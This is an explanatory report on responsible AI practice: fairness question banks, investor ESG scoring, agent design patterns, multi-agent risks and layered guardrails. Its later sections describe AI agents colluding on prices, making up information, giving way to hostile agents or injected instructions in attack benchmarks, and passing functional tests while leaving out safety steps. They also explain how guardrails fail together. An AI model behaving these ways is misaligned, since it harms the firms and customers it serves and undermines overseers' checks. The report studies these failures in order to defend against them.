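In their August 2026 article for CSIRO, Bano and Zowghi argue that bias is usually hard to find because no single person creates it. They mention a US lawsuit alleging that AI screening tools from Workday, whose hiring software many large employers use, discriminated by age, disability and race. Workday denies this. In Bano and Zowghi's recruitment experiment, the models preferred men, and their pictures of preferred candidates also leaned towards younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned people.

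The lender's model could become unfair through a series of decisions by different people. An analyst picks ten years of past loans as training data, including years when officers turned away most applicants from certain suburbs. A developer defines a good customer as one who repaid, but the lender can only know who repaid among people who got a loan. A manager sets the score needed for approval, and loan officers make more exceptions for applicants who remind them of themselves. Complaints staff decide which complaints to pass on. Each decision may look reasonable to the person making it, who may know nothing about the others.

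A test of approval rates would show the gap between groups but not its cause. The question bank can help find the cause because it has questions for different people at different stages. Of its 32 fairness questions, 12 are about finding bias in data and models, and 20 are about who is affected and whether the team has considered and involved a diverse range of people. One fairness question at the planning stage is about which demographic groups the team is giving priority, and another at the design stage is about the limitations of the data. The answers could lead the lender back to the analyst's choice of loans.

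None of the 61 AI governance studies that Batool and colleagues reviewed included the people who build AI systems in what needs governing.

### A version for investors

Investors can use the questions too. From 2023 to 2024, Data61 worked with the Australian fund manager Alphinity on a way to judge how responsibly companies use AI. The method builds on ESG analysis, in which investors look at a company's environmental, social and governance record as well as its finances.

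Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) draws on interviews with 28 listed companies and desk research on another 25. About 60 per cent of the 28 were Australian, and a quarter were financial firms. Forty per cent had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10 per cent, or about three companies, had published one. The team also repeatedly found companies that had a framework but showed little sign of using it.

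The sample probably gives too favourable a picture of companies in general, because companies that declined often said that their practices were immature. According to Alphinity and CSIRO, 34 per cent of the invited companies declined, which would mean about 42 invitations. But Perera, Lee and colleagues (2024) say in *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* that the team invited more than 100, so over 70 per cent did not take part. They also say that the interviews lasted an hour and that the team took notes instead of recording them.

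Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating ESG and AI*, set out the resulting framework in three steps:

1. The investor works out how much a company's use of AI matters, starting from 27 common uses in nine sectors. Credit scoring is one of those whose risks could spread through the whole economy.
2. The investor gives the company a point for each of ten signs of good governance, such as a board that is formally responsible for AI. Eight or more points count as high.
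3. The investor scores the company from 0 to 5 on 42 questions based on the question bank. An average below 1.5 is "unacceptable" and one of 4.5 or more is "strong".

The scores in the third step measure how much a company discloses. A lender that tests its model carefully but tells investors nothing would get 0, and one that gives a full account of mediocre practices could get 5. This scoring is a sensible way to push companies to disclose more, since outsiders can judge only what they can see, but "strong" is a misleading label for what it measures.

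Some evidence suggests that investor pressure leads to disclosure. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) describes a separate campaign in which investors approached 76 companies about ethical AI. Fifty-two responded in some way, and disclosure of AI principles rose during the campaign. This is only a correlation, and some of the companies may have been planning to publish anyway. Principles are also easier to disclose than practical controls. In June 2026 the asset manager Amundi wrote that many companies now had principles but disclosed little about their controls. Alphinity's *One Year On* says that using Data61's framework led to some notable discussions with companies, which is weaker evidence than a change in what the companies did.

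### Answers for show

The main objection to any list of questions is that people can answer it for show. Lee and colleagues admit that their yes/no questions risk encouraging a "checkbox mentality", and their scoring example illustrates this risk. To check a system against the EU's AI Act, a company answers 21 questions and gets one point for each yes. A score of 21 means full compliance, and lower scores count as partial compliance down to a threshold the company sets. A lender with no human oversight of its model could answer yes to the other 20 questions and get the same rating as a lender missing a single document.

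The team's remedy is to ask for evidence and numbers, but numbers can also be misleading. One metric in the investor version is how many AI incidents a company has reported externally, and a zero could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the company didn't report what did. Lee and colleagues also haven't yet written guidance on judging answers to the full question bank because it is so large.

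The other part of the objection is that a list covers only the hazards its writers thought of. Lee and colleagues chose 13 questions for AI agents and could trace 11 of them to existing frameworks. The other two, about recording and checking the outside tools and agents that an agent uses, came from none of the seven sources. Such gaps are likely to matter more as agents gain capabilities nobody foresaw.

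Defenders can reply that the questions set a minimum, which is worth having even if it is incomplete. The drug discovery leader did not know about a hazard that other people did, and a list is an easy way to pass on such knowledge. The answers also leave a record, so if the lender says it looked for a simpler model, an auditor or regulator can ask to see the comparison with the scorecard. An executive who might have left the subject unmentioned has to think harder before signing a false statement.

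This is a good reply as long as someone outside the project reads the record and the answers have evidence attached. Lee and colleagues' trials did not test this, because the assessors relied largely on what people told them in interviews. A lender's internal auditors could test it cheaply by picking ten answers at random each year and asking for the evidence behind them.

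## Designing an AI agent from known patterns

To answer the question bank's items on AI agents, a team needs to know what an agent consists of. An agent plans and carries out its own steps, so its designers have more choices to make than a chatbot's designers do. Data61 researchers covered these choices in two works, a reference architecture for agents and a catalogue of 18 patterns.

### The parts of an agent

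Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) based the reference architecture in *Towards Responsible Generative AI* on a review of 57 studies and their own work on an agent for scientific discovery and an assistant for responsible AI. To see how the parts fit together, suppose a building firm has an agent that buys its materials, and a site manager types, "Get the timber for the Harris Street deck by Friday."

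The agent first has to turn this message into a goal it can act on, with a type of timber, a quantity and an address. Once the manager confirms the goal, the agent writes prompts for its foundation model, often from a template so that every request has the same form.

The agent relies on memory for details the manager left out. Short-term memory is whatever fits into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Long-term memory is what the agent stores outside the window, such as the firm's past orders. The model can use this only after the agent finds the relevant part and copies it into the window. If the agent misses an old note saying that the firm uses only treated timber outdoors, the model will plan without it.

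The planning component splits the goal into steps, such as calculating quantities, comparing suppliers, placing the order and booking delivery. An execution engine carries out and tracks the steps. It can call tools, such as the firm's stock database, or pass work to other agents. Lu and colleagues distinguish coordinator agents, which mostly plan and delegate, from worker agents, which do particular tasks. Some agents can also create new tools and agents.

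This freedom makes accountability harder. If the wrong timber arrives, the fault could lie with the firm, the company that trained the model or the maker of a tool. The architecture therefore has plug-in components for responsible AI, including guardrails and two patterns from the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue. One is a black box recorder that covers every component. The other is a bill of materials, which lets the agent refuse to run an outside tool or agent of doubtful origin. An explainer gives the reasons for choosing a supplier, although Lu and colleagues warn that such explanations can be hard to verify.

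Lu and colleagues evaluated the architecture by matching its components to those of two existing systems. MetaGPT is a group of agents that play the roles in a software company, and HuggingGPT uses a language model to pick other AI models for a task. Both systems fitted, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the architecture was complete and usable. This was a lenient test, because they had built the architecture from descriptions of existing agents and two more agents of the same generation were likely to fit. They found no guardrails in HuggingGPT and no black box recorder in MetaGPT, but did not examine whether these omissions made either system worse.

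### The catalogue and its decision model

Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, drew 18 patterns from the same 57 studies, then searched company documents and other practitioner material for real uses of each. The patterns cover six design problems:

| Design problem | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Understanding the goal | Passive goal creator, proactive goal creator, prompt/response optimiser |
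| Querying the model | One-shot querying, incremental querying, retrieval of outside information |
| Planning | Single-path plan, multi-path plan |
| Reviewing the plan | Self-reflection, cross-reflection, human reflection |
| Working with other agents | Voting, roles, debate |
| Connecting and checking | Tool and agent registry, agent adapter, guardrails, agent evaluator |

The entries follow much the same template as the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, but they also list "forces", the considerations that make the problem hard. For example, users want quick answers but often give vague instructions.

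The decision model is a chart that links design problems to patterns. For example, it leads to one pattern if the agent should capture information about the user's surroundings and another if it should not. The chart shows the strengths and drawbacks of each pattern. It has no fixed order because the patterns concern separate components, and a team can combine several.

The chart shows a team what it would gain and give up by using a pattern, but not how much. The building firm's developers can learn from it that review by a second model makes the reasoning more certain and costs more, but they would have to find out whether the extra certainty was worth 20 cents an order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits and drawbacks still need proper measures. They also describe using some patterns in research projects, including an assistant that reads a phone's screen and operates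 its apps. These projects show that developers can build with the patterns, but not that the results were better than with other designs.

### Setting the goal and making the plan

A passive goal creator works from what the user says and what the agent finds in memory. It is quick and simple, and the site manager knows exactly what the agent was told. But a request for timber "by Friday" could mean that the order should be placed by Friday or that the timber should arrive by then.

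A proactive goal creator also gathers information the user didn't type, for instance from screenshots, mouse clicks or a camera. The purchasing agent might notice that the manager has the deck drawings open and read the quantities from them. This can also help people whose disabilities make typing difficult. Liu and colleagues list two drawbacks, the cost of the extra data and more communication between agent and user. They say the agent should notify people when it captures their surroundings, but they don't list privacy as a drawback. They probably should, because a screenshot of the drawings could also include the manager's email.

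The agent then needs a plan. With one-shot querying, it calls the model once for all the steps, which is fast and cheap but can oversimplify a complicated job. With incremental querying, it calls the model at each step, so it can use what it has just learned and a person can intervene along the way. A 50-step job might then need 50 calls instead of one.

A plan can have one path or several. A single path is efficient and easy to follow, but leaves little room for the user's preferences. A multi-path plan offers alternatives at each step, so the manager could choose a cheaper supplier with slower delivery. The number of possible plans grows quickly, with three options at each of five steps making 3⁵ = 243. The agent has to discard most of them early, and may discard a good one. For a routine timber order, a single path with a question to the manager about price or speed is probably enough.

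### Reviewing the work, with numbers

In self-reflection, the agent checks and revises its own plan. This avoids the overhead of communicating with others, but the check is only as good as the agent's ability to judge its own work. In cross-reflection, a different agent or model checks the plan. It may spot errors that the planner can't, but the firm has to pay for it, and if the advice causes harm, responsibility is harder to establish. Human reflection lets the manager object before the agent acts and supply knowledge that isn't in any database, but it takes up people's time, and their feedback can be as vague as their instructions.

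Review matters because small errors add up. Liu and colleagues warn that slight deviations in a few steps of a long plan can greatly reduce the chance of overall success. Suppose the agent needs 50 steps for a large order and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, the probability that all 50 steps succeed is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now add a reviewer that checks every step and catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the probability becomes

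(1 − 0.02 × 0.2)⁵⁰ = 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82

The calculation assumes that a single wrong step spoils the order, that the reviewer never damages a correct step, and that it is equally good at catching every kind of error. Changing these assumptions, or the number of steps, makes a large difference:

| Case | Error rate per step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, no review | 2% | 36% |
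| 50 steps, review corrects 80% of errors | 0.4% | 82% |
| The same, but the reviewer shares the blind spots behind half the errors | 1.2% | 55% |
| Review corrects 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps | 1.4% | 50% |
| 25 steps, no review | 2% | 60% |

The 36 per cent is probably too low because it assumes that errors are independent. Over 100 orders of 50 steps each, the agent would make about 100 errors, which would affect about 64 orders if they were independent. But one misreading of the drawings might cause four errors in the same order, and if all the errors came in fours, only about 25 orders would go wrong.

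The 82 per cent is too high because it assumes that the reviewer doesn't share the planner's blind spots. Part of the evidence is a study of more than 350 language models by Kim, Garg and colleagues, cited in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, models that erred independently would agree only a third of the time. Using a different model as the reviewer is therefore sensible, but it will catch fewer errors than the simple calculation implies.

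Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. This is a good reason to focus most of the review effort on the plan.

It also suggests where to use people. If a manager had to approve all 50 steps, it would be easier to order the timber by phone. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a stream of requests come to trust the machine too much, get tired and start approving without thinking. They suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are costly or hard to undo. For the building firm, that could mean one human check of the plan and another before payment.

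### Cooperation by vote, role or debate

Several agents can also work on the same task. In voting-based cooperation, each agent chooses among the candidate answers and the majority wins. If three agents are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If the agents all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90 per cent and the firm has paid for three answers with no improvement. Some evidence suggests that language models are poor at providing variety. In a study by Yang and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues mention, agents and people voted on 24 urban projects, and the agents tended to make uniform choices while the people's choices were diverse. Voting does help with accountability, because it records which agent supported what.

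Role-based cooperation divides the work among agents. One plans, another assigns tasks and others carry them out. Each has a clear responsibility, and the system can replace one that fails with another in the same role. But the agents have to communicate more, and that communication can fail. Reid and colleagues cite research by Cemri and colleagues that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. Their main remedy is to make agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. If the planner leaves the "treated or untreated" field blank, the buyer agent can stop and ask.

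In debate-based cooperation, agents exchange answers and criticisms until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. People can inspect the arguments, and agents can learn from each other's objections. But costs rise with the number of agents, and the agents may agree on a wrong answer. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues report that agents tend to move towards the apparent majority even when it is wrong. In one experiment they cite, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

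Some of the remedies are easy to implement, such as having the agents give their first answers before seeing each other's and varying the order in which they contribute. Mixing models from different companies also helps, but not reliably. In a public experiment called AI Village, agents from several companies spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

Roles suit the timber order best because the work divides into different jobs. Voting makes more sense for a question with one right answer, such as how many boards the drawings require, provided the agents really differ from one another. Debate is harder to justify here, since the agents are unlikely to have information the site manager lacks.

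### A theory for the patterns

A catalogue of patterns gives little explanation of why they work or what happens when a team combines them. In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) argue that existing catalogues either cover only narrow prompting techniques or lack the formal rigour that organisations need when they must account for what their systems do. They add that catalogues rarely deal with systems in which people and agents work together.

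The criticism partly fits the Data61 catalogue. The main role it gives people is reviewing an agent's plan, and it describes benefits in phrases such as "reasoning certainty" that have no exact definition.

Milosevic and Rabhi offer 46 patterns of their own and base their theory on ISO/IEC 15414, an international standard that provides a formal language for describing how organisations and their computer systems work together. Its central concept is a community, a set of roles that people or software can fill. Rules specify what each role must, may and must not do. Milosevic and Rabhi represent these rules as tokens that participants hold: a burden for an obligation, a permit for a permission and an embargo for a prohibition.

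In the building firm, the site manager could give the purchasing agent a permit to spend up to A$8,000 and an embargo on new suppliers. If the agent delegates the order to another agent, it passes on the permit, and software can trace the permit back to the manager. A developer could then check that no sequence of delegations lets an agent place an order without authority. This check gives much stronger assurance than a note in a catalogue that roles make accountability easier.

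Milosevic and Rabhi sort their patterns into 11 for simple task-performing agents, 22 for agents that pursue goals and 13 for communities, though they provide a formal model only for communities. The model can show that an agent had permission to buy the timber, but not that it bought the right timber. It also doesn't help a team choose between self-reflection and cross-reflection, or estimate how many errors either would catch. Milosevic and Rabhi demonstrated the approach on one case, a system for clinical trial matching.

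### When the other agent belongs to someone else

The building firm can choose the patterns for all of its own agents. It can't do so for the timber yard's agent. This is the subject of Reid and colleagues' report, which the federal industry department funded. It was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. Reid and colleagues start from the point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each of them is safe alone. Their main message is that the rules the agents have in common determine which controls are available and who can apply them. They distinguish three situations:

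| Common rules | Building firm's situation | What can go wrong | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Its planner passes work to its buyer | One agent's error spreads to the next | The firm |
| Several organisations accept shared rules | It trades with timber yards on a marketplace | Agents read terms differently, or prices rise together | The firm for its own agent, the marketplace for the rest |
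| No shared rules | Its agent deals with strangers on the open web | Fake identities, hidden instructions | The firm can limit its exposure, but the rest needs public standards |

A marketplace can require both agents to use the same order form, but they may still interpret its fields differently. If the form has a "deadline" field, the builder's agent may enter Friday as the day the timber must arrive, while the timber yard's agent reads it as the day the truck must leave. The timber then arrives on Monday, even though both agents followed their instructions. More self-reflection wouldn't help, because each agent's plan is correct under its own interpretation, so the firms have to agree on definitions in advance.

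An agent can also act on authority that has since been reduced. In an example from the report, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Designing the agent to check again just before committing would prevent this. Once the deal is done, however, the buyer can't reverse it alone. It needs a dispute process or a cooling-off period, which only the marketplace can provide.

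The black box recorder has a similar limit, because it records only one firm's side of the deal. Working out what happened also requires the other side's records and a way to tell whether anyone has altered them. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign its own records and that all participants share a system for identifying agents.

Price-fixing is the clearest case in which designing each agent well isn't enough. If several timber yards tell their agents to maximise profit, each agent may learn from the others' prices that undercutting only starts a price war. Prices can then settle at a high level without the agents exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms didn't use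 language models, but Reid and colleagues also cite simulations in which language-model agents raised prices in the same way.

Data61's review patterns check a plan against the user's goals, and this plan meets them. The timber yards profit at the builder's expense, so they have little reason to intervene. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved.

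Much of the evidence for such failures comes from simulations and older kinds of software. The companies Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose, and those that let agents deal with outsiders mostly limited those agents to narrow tasks. But a company may be dealing with outside agents without knowing it, because customers have begun to send their own agents to services designed for people.

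On the open web, the firm has no marketplace to appeal to. In *When AI agents interact*, the National AI Centre's summary of the report, Solomon (2026) advises organisations to assume that an unknown agent might attack or manipulate theirs, and to limit what their own agent can access. Technical standards for identifying agents exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials, so an agent with a bad record can return under another name. The building firm could reasonably let its agent collect prices from the open web but require a person to place the order.

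## Layering guardrails around a running agent

The patterns in the agent catalogue mostly shape how an agent plans its work. Once the building firm's agent is running and can spend money, the firm also needs a way to intervene when the agent is about to do harm. One of Liu and colleagues' 18 patterns is a guardrail that checks images and sound as well as text, but any single guardrail will miss some cases. Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, all at Data61, proposed surrounding an agent with several guardrails in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (2024), which they presented at an IEEE software architecture conference in 2025.

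### Where the image comes from

The psychologist James Reason first proposed the Swiss cheese model in 1990, according to the journal article *Patient safety in dentistry*. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the person it could hurt, and every barrier has holes. In a hospital, the slices might be the doctor who prescribes a drug, the pharmacist who checks the dose and the nurse who gives it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random and that the patient is harmed when they all line up.

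*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason called front-line mistakes active failures and weaknesses in management or design latent failures. At the building firm, a clerk who approves a payment without reading it commits an active failure. A supplier file that nobody updates is a latent failure, and probably the more serious of the two, because it can open a hole in several slices at once.

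### What the review produced

Shamsujjoha and colleagues searched for studies in March 2024 and scored them from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as relevance to agents and how well the study evaluated its guardrails. From the final 32 studies, they built a taxonomy that describes a guardrail mainly by the quality it protects, the point in the agent's work where it acts, and what it does when triggered.

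The taxonomy has 14 qualities. Seven concern the agent's behaviour: accuracy, efficiency, privacy, security, safety, fairness and compliance. The other seven are features of a good guardrail, such as whether people can understand the guardrail's decisions or move it to another agent. Contestability is missing, although it is one of Australia's eight principles. Data61 researchers included it in the requirements for a real assistant for tax professionals. *AgentArcEval* (2025) describes how they and the project's stakeholders picked seven qualities from a list of 11.

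A guardrail can act on the prompt, on intermediate results or on the final result. It can also act on ten things the agent uses or produces, including its goals, memory, plans, tools and foundation model. Shamsujjoha and colleagues list 13 actions, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Stopping something:** block it, defer it until more information arrives, or isolate a suspect component.
- **Changing it:** filter out part of the content, or modify it.
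- **Getting a judgement:** flag it, validate it against set criteria, ask another agent to evaluate it, or bring in a human.
- **Coping with failure:** retry, fall back to the previous step, send several requests in parallel, or keep a backup.

They also matched actions to targets. For example, a guardrail on an agent's memory can filter or isolate it. They inferred some of these matches themselves and offer them only as illustrations. They did not test the resulting architecture in operation, so the paper describes options but does not measure how much safer a layered agent is.

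### One invoice, five checks

Suppose the timber yard delivers the boards and emails an invoice for A$7,400. The site manager forwards it to the agent and asks it to pay.

| Point | What a guardrail could check | What it does if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | May this manager request payments? Does the attached invoice contain anything other than billing details? | Blocks the request, or filters the attachment |
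| Plan | Does the agent intend to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record before paying? | Sends the agent back to plan again |
| Tool call | Is the amount under the A$8,000 limit, is the account the one on file, and is the invoice still unpaid? | Blocks the payment, or asks a person |
| Result | Did the bank confirm A$7,400 to that account? | Flags the payment for a person |
| Final output | Does the agent's message to the manager match the bank's record? | Corrects the message |

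Stopping a bad payment costs the firm almost nothing until the agent makes the tool call. After that, the guardrails can only report the problem. The right action also depends on where in the run a guardrail steps in. Retrying a badly worded prompt is harmless, but if the bank's system times out and a guardrail repeats the payment, the timber yard may be paid twice. The guardrail should first check whether the original payment went through.

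Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, call the Data61 taxonomy the closest forerunner of their own design, but argue that guardrails should be sorted by when the information they need becomes available rather than by what they guard. At the start, the firm knows who is asking and what its policies allow. It learns whether the timber arrived only when the agent looks at the delivery record, and what the bank did only once the payment is under way, so no check on the plan can settle those questions. Their example is a care robot that has permission to visit three rooms and then finds one closed for a clinical procedure.

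This position paper has no experiments, and its claim that an agent needs at least three layers depends on how it defines safety. The point about timing is sound, though. It suggests running each check when the facts are available but the damage can still be prevented, which for an invoice means just before the payment call.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A guardrail can be a fixed rule, a trained model or a mixture. The A$8,000 limit is a rule, so software compares two numbers and gives the same answer every time. It can't detect that "site sundries" is an odd description for a load of timber. A guard model, which checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions, might detect this, but it might also be wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between broad coverage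 with weak enforcement and strong enforcement with limited scope.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how many of the requirements in agents' policies software could enforce. They used the existing policies of an airline's customer service agent and a voice assistant for cars. An assistant for medical records had no policy, so they had language models write one. The three policies contained 126 relevant requirements. Software could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent, nearly all with a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before the airline agent cancels it. Oddly, Data61's table doesn't list validation among the actions for tools, although it was the most common kind of rule that Hong and colleagues found useful.

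They then ran the agents with the full policy in the prompt, with and without the rules in software:

| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, no guardrails | The same, with guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
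| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |

In another 50 medical tasks, simulated users tried to make the agent break a rule, and without guardrails it did so in 62 per cent of them.

The zeros are guaranteed, because Hong and colleagues counted only violations of rules that their software enforces. The completion figures are more informative. The guardrails did not make the agent less useful here, contrary to a common assumption. The airline gains could be chance, but the car and medical gains were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that a blocked agent gets a message saying what was wrong and can try another way, whereas an unblocked one finishes with the wrong result.

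Rules still take work to write. Hong and colleagues left ten enforceable medical requirements out of the experiment because they lacked the expertise to decide, for example, which dosage units are appropriate. The building firm would need its accountant to help write the invoice rules. No rule they considered could enforce about a quarter of the requirements, such as those on tone, made-up information and whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

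### What stacking buys

Suppose the firm puts three checks on the payment call, and each misses 10 per cent of bad payments. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Out of 10,000 bad payments, ten get through.

Now suppose that all three checks compare the invoice with the same supplier file, and that in 5 per cent of cases the file is wrong in a way that makes a bad payment look good. All three then pass it. In the other 95 per cent of cases they fail independently, as before:

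0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

About 510 of the 10,000 bad payments get through, some fifty times more. Adding layers or improving them hardly helps:

| Design | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers, shared weakness in 5% of cases | 5.10% |
| Ten layers, same shared weakness | 5.00% |
| Three layers that each miss 5% instead of 10% in the other cases | 5.01% |
| Three original layers, shared weakness in 1% of cases | 1.10% |

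The firm would do better to have one check use a different source, such as the account number on the signed supply contract, than to buy seven more guardrails.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme case. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different cases from the others to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases.

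Nuclear engineers treat independence, diversity of design and redundancy as separate requirements. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists all three. Independence means that one cause can't defeat several layers, and redundancy means having backups. A second copy of the same guard model adds redundancy, which helps if the first copy crashes, but it will probably make the same misjudgements.

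Shamsujjoha and colleagues say that the holes sit in different places in different layers, so one layer often covers another's gaps, but their review doesn't establish this. Their architecture also makes it easy to overcount the layers that guard against a particular failure. For example, a slice that protects privacy in prompts and one that protects security in tools don't back each other up. If only one filter looks for personal data and it misses 10 per cent, that 10 per cent leaks out however many other slices the agent has. Miss rates can be multiplied only across layers that could each catch the same bad action.

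False alarms add up too. If each of three checks wrongly stops 2 per cent of valid invoices, independently of the others, then together they stop

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

or about 59 in every 1,000. Someone has to deal with those, and Ramnauth and colleagues warn that heavy layering adds delay and friction for users.

### Do real guardrails fail together?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the independence assumption on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as deleting a database. A guardrail should block 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

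| Pair of layers | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (miss 13.4%) and one model (misses 10.5%) | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models (each misses 10.5%) | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Together, the rules and the model let through almost exactly as much as the multiplication predicts. The two models together let through nearly five times the predicted amount, even though the second model was more accurate on its own than the rules were.

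Yang also added a fourth layer to groups of three models. Across the four possible groups, adding rules caught 86 actions that the three models had let through, while adding a fourth model caught 22. Those figures count a referral to a human as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the figures are 31 and 21, so a firm needs to know whether anyone will read the referrals. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of models hadn't already caught. The miss rate a vendor advertises for a single guardrail is therefore a poor guide to what the guardrail would add to a stack.

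It is less clear why models fail together. Depending on the method, Yang could attribute between 32 and 62 per cent of the overlap to cases that are hard for any judge. Some of the rest may come from similar training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs shared failures. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, upgrading both the agent and its guard model could improve each of them but leave the firm with less protection from the pair than it expects.

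Yang's result does not mean that any set of rules will work. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third, which covered unfamiliar tasks such as managing cloud systems, the rules missed 52.9 per cent, and the pairs of rules and models were only about halfway to independence.

### Deliberate attacks

Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the guardrails, and in Reason's image the holes line up by chance. Someone trying to defraud the building firm will look for a hole, so the 0.1 per cent figure can't be relied on against that person. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layered defences but describes them as unlikely to be enough on their own, because they focus on preventing accidents.

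In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested a layered design against attacks from six benchmarks, including malicious instructions in outside data, compromised agents and attempts to extract private information. The guardrails cut the attack success rate from 27.1–30.9 per cent to 4.2–8.8 per cent, depending on which of three models ran the agent, and the agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks. Several rival guardrails also reduced successful attacks, but agents using them often completed fewer tasks.

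Kachuee and colleagues then switched layers on and off for one of the models:

| Guardrails in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed checks on routes, message formats and capabilities | 26.4% |
| Guard models inside each agent | 7.8% |
| Guard models inside each agent, plus models that check messages against each agent's role | 5.1% |
| All of these | 4.8% |

Here the fixed rules did almost nothing, unlike those of Hong and colleagues, probably because the two teams' rules checked different things. Hong and colleagues' software checked a requested action against facts, such as who owns the ticket. The fixed checks in MAS-Guard covered which agents may communicate, in what format and with what abilities, and an attack can arrive through a permitted route in a valid format. For the invoice, checking that the account matches the contract would stop far more fraud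 than checking that the purchasing agent may contact the bank.

One of their test cases shows how one layer can catch what others miss, as in the Swiss cheese model. A request expanded a quiz task for one student into access to every student's records. The guard models inside the agent and the fixed checks both missed it, but the check against the agent's role blocked it.

The design depends on a trusted owner to describe each agent's role correctly. With an outside agent such as the timber yard's, it can check only incoming and outgoing messages and can't undo anything that agent has already done. Kachuee and colleagues also counted every successful attack equally, so the percentages don't show how much damage the remaining attacks would do.

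### Harm from something left undone

Nearly all of these guardrails check for actions the agent shouldn't take. Suppose the agent pays the right amount to the right account but never marks the invoice as paid. Every action it took was acceptable, but a week later another agent finds the invoice still listed as unpaid and pays it again.

In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied necessary safety steps that software-writing agents leave undone. In one run, an agent added a feature that keeps users logged in, passed the functional tests and stopped without making the server reject expired sessions, so an old login still worked. Among runs of the model GLM-5.3 that produced working code, 57 per cent left out a necessary safety step and 30 per cent contained a forbidden action.

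The researchers then assembled 240 runs, half of them with at least one omission, and had two experienced engineers check the labels. They asked 14 models to list what each agent had failed to do. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49 per cent of the omissions. None of the three existing guard models found more than 5.6 per cent. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on forbidden actions teaches a model to judge what is in the record but not to notice what is missing.

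They trained their own guard model on 40,000 artificial examples, and it found 58 per cent. They then tested it by having it advise a coding agent when the agent first tried to finish. Over 186 tasks, the share of solutions that both worked and passed the security tests rose from 6.5 to 15.1 per cent, while the share that worked at all barely changed, from 27.4 to 26.9 per cent. Simply telling the agent to recheck its work for safety problems raised the secure share only to 8.1 per cent. Even with the new guard, almost half of the working solutions were insecure.

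For a routine job, the building firm can handle much of this with a fixed rule at the final output. The agent cannot report that it has finished until the ledger shows the invoice as paid and the bank session is closed. Data61's taxonomy allows such a rule, since "validate" can apply to a whole workflow. But someone has to think of each step in advance, and the coding tasks had so many possible omissions that nobody had written them all down.

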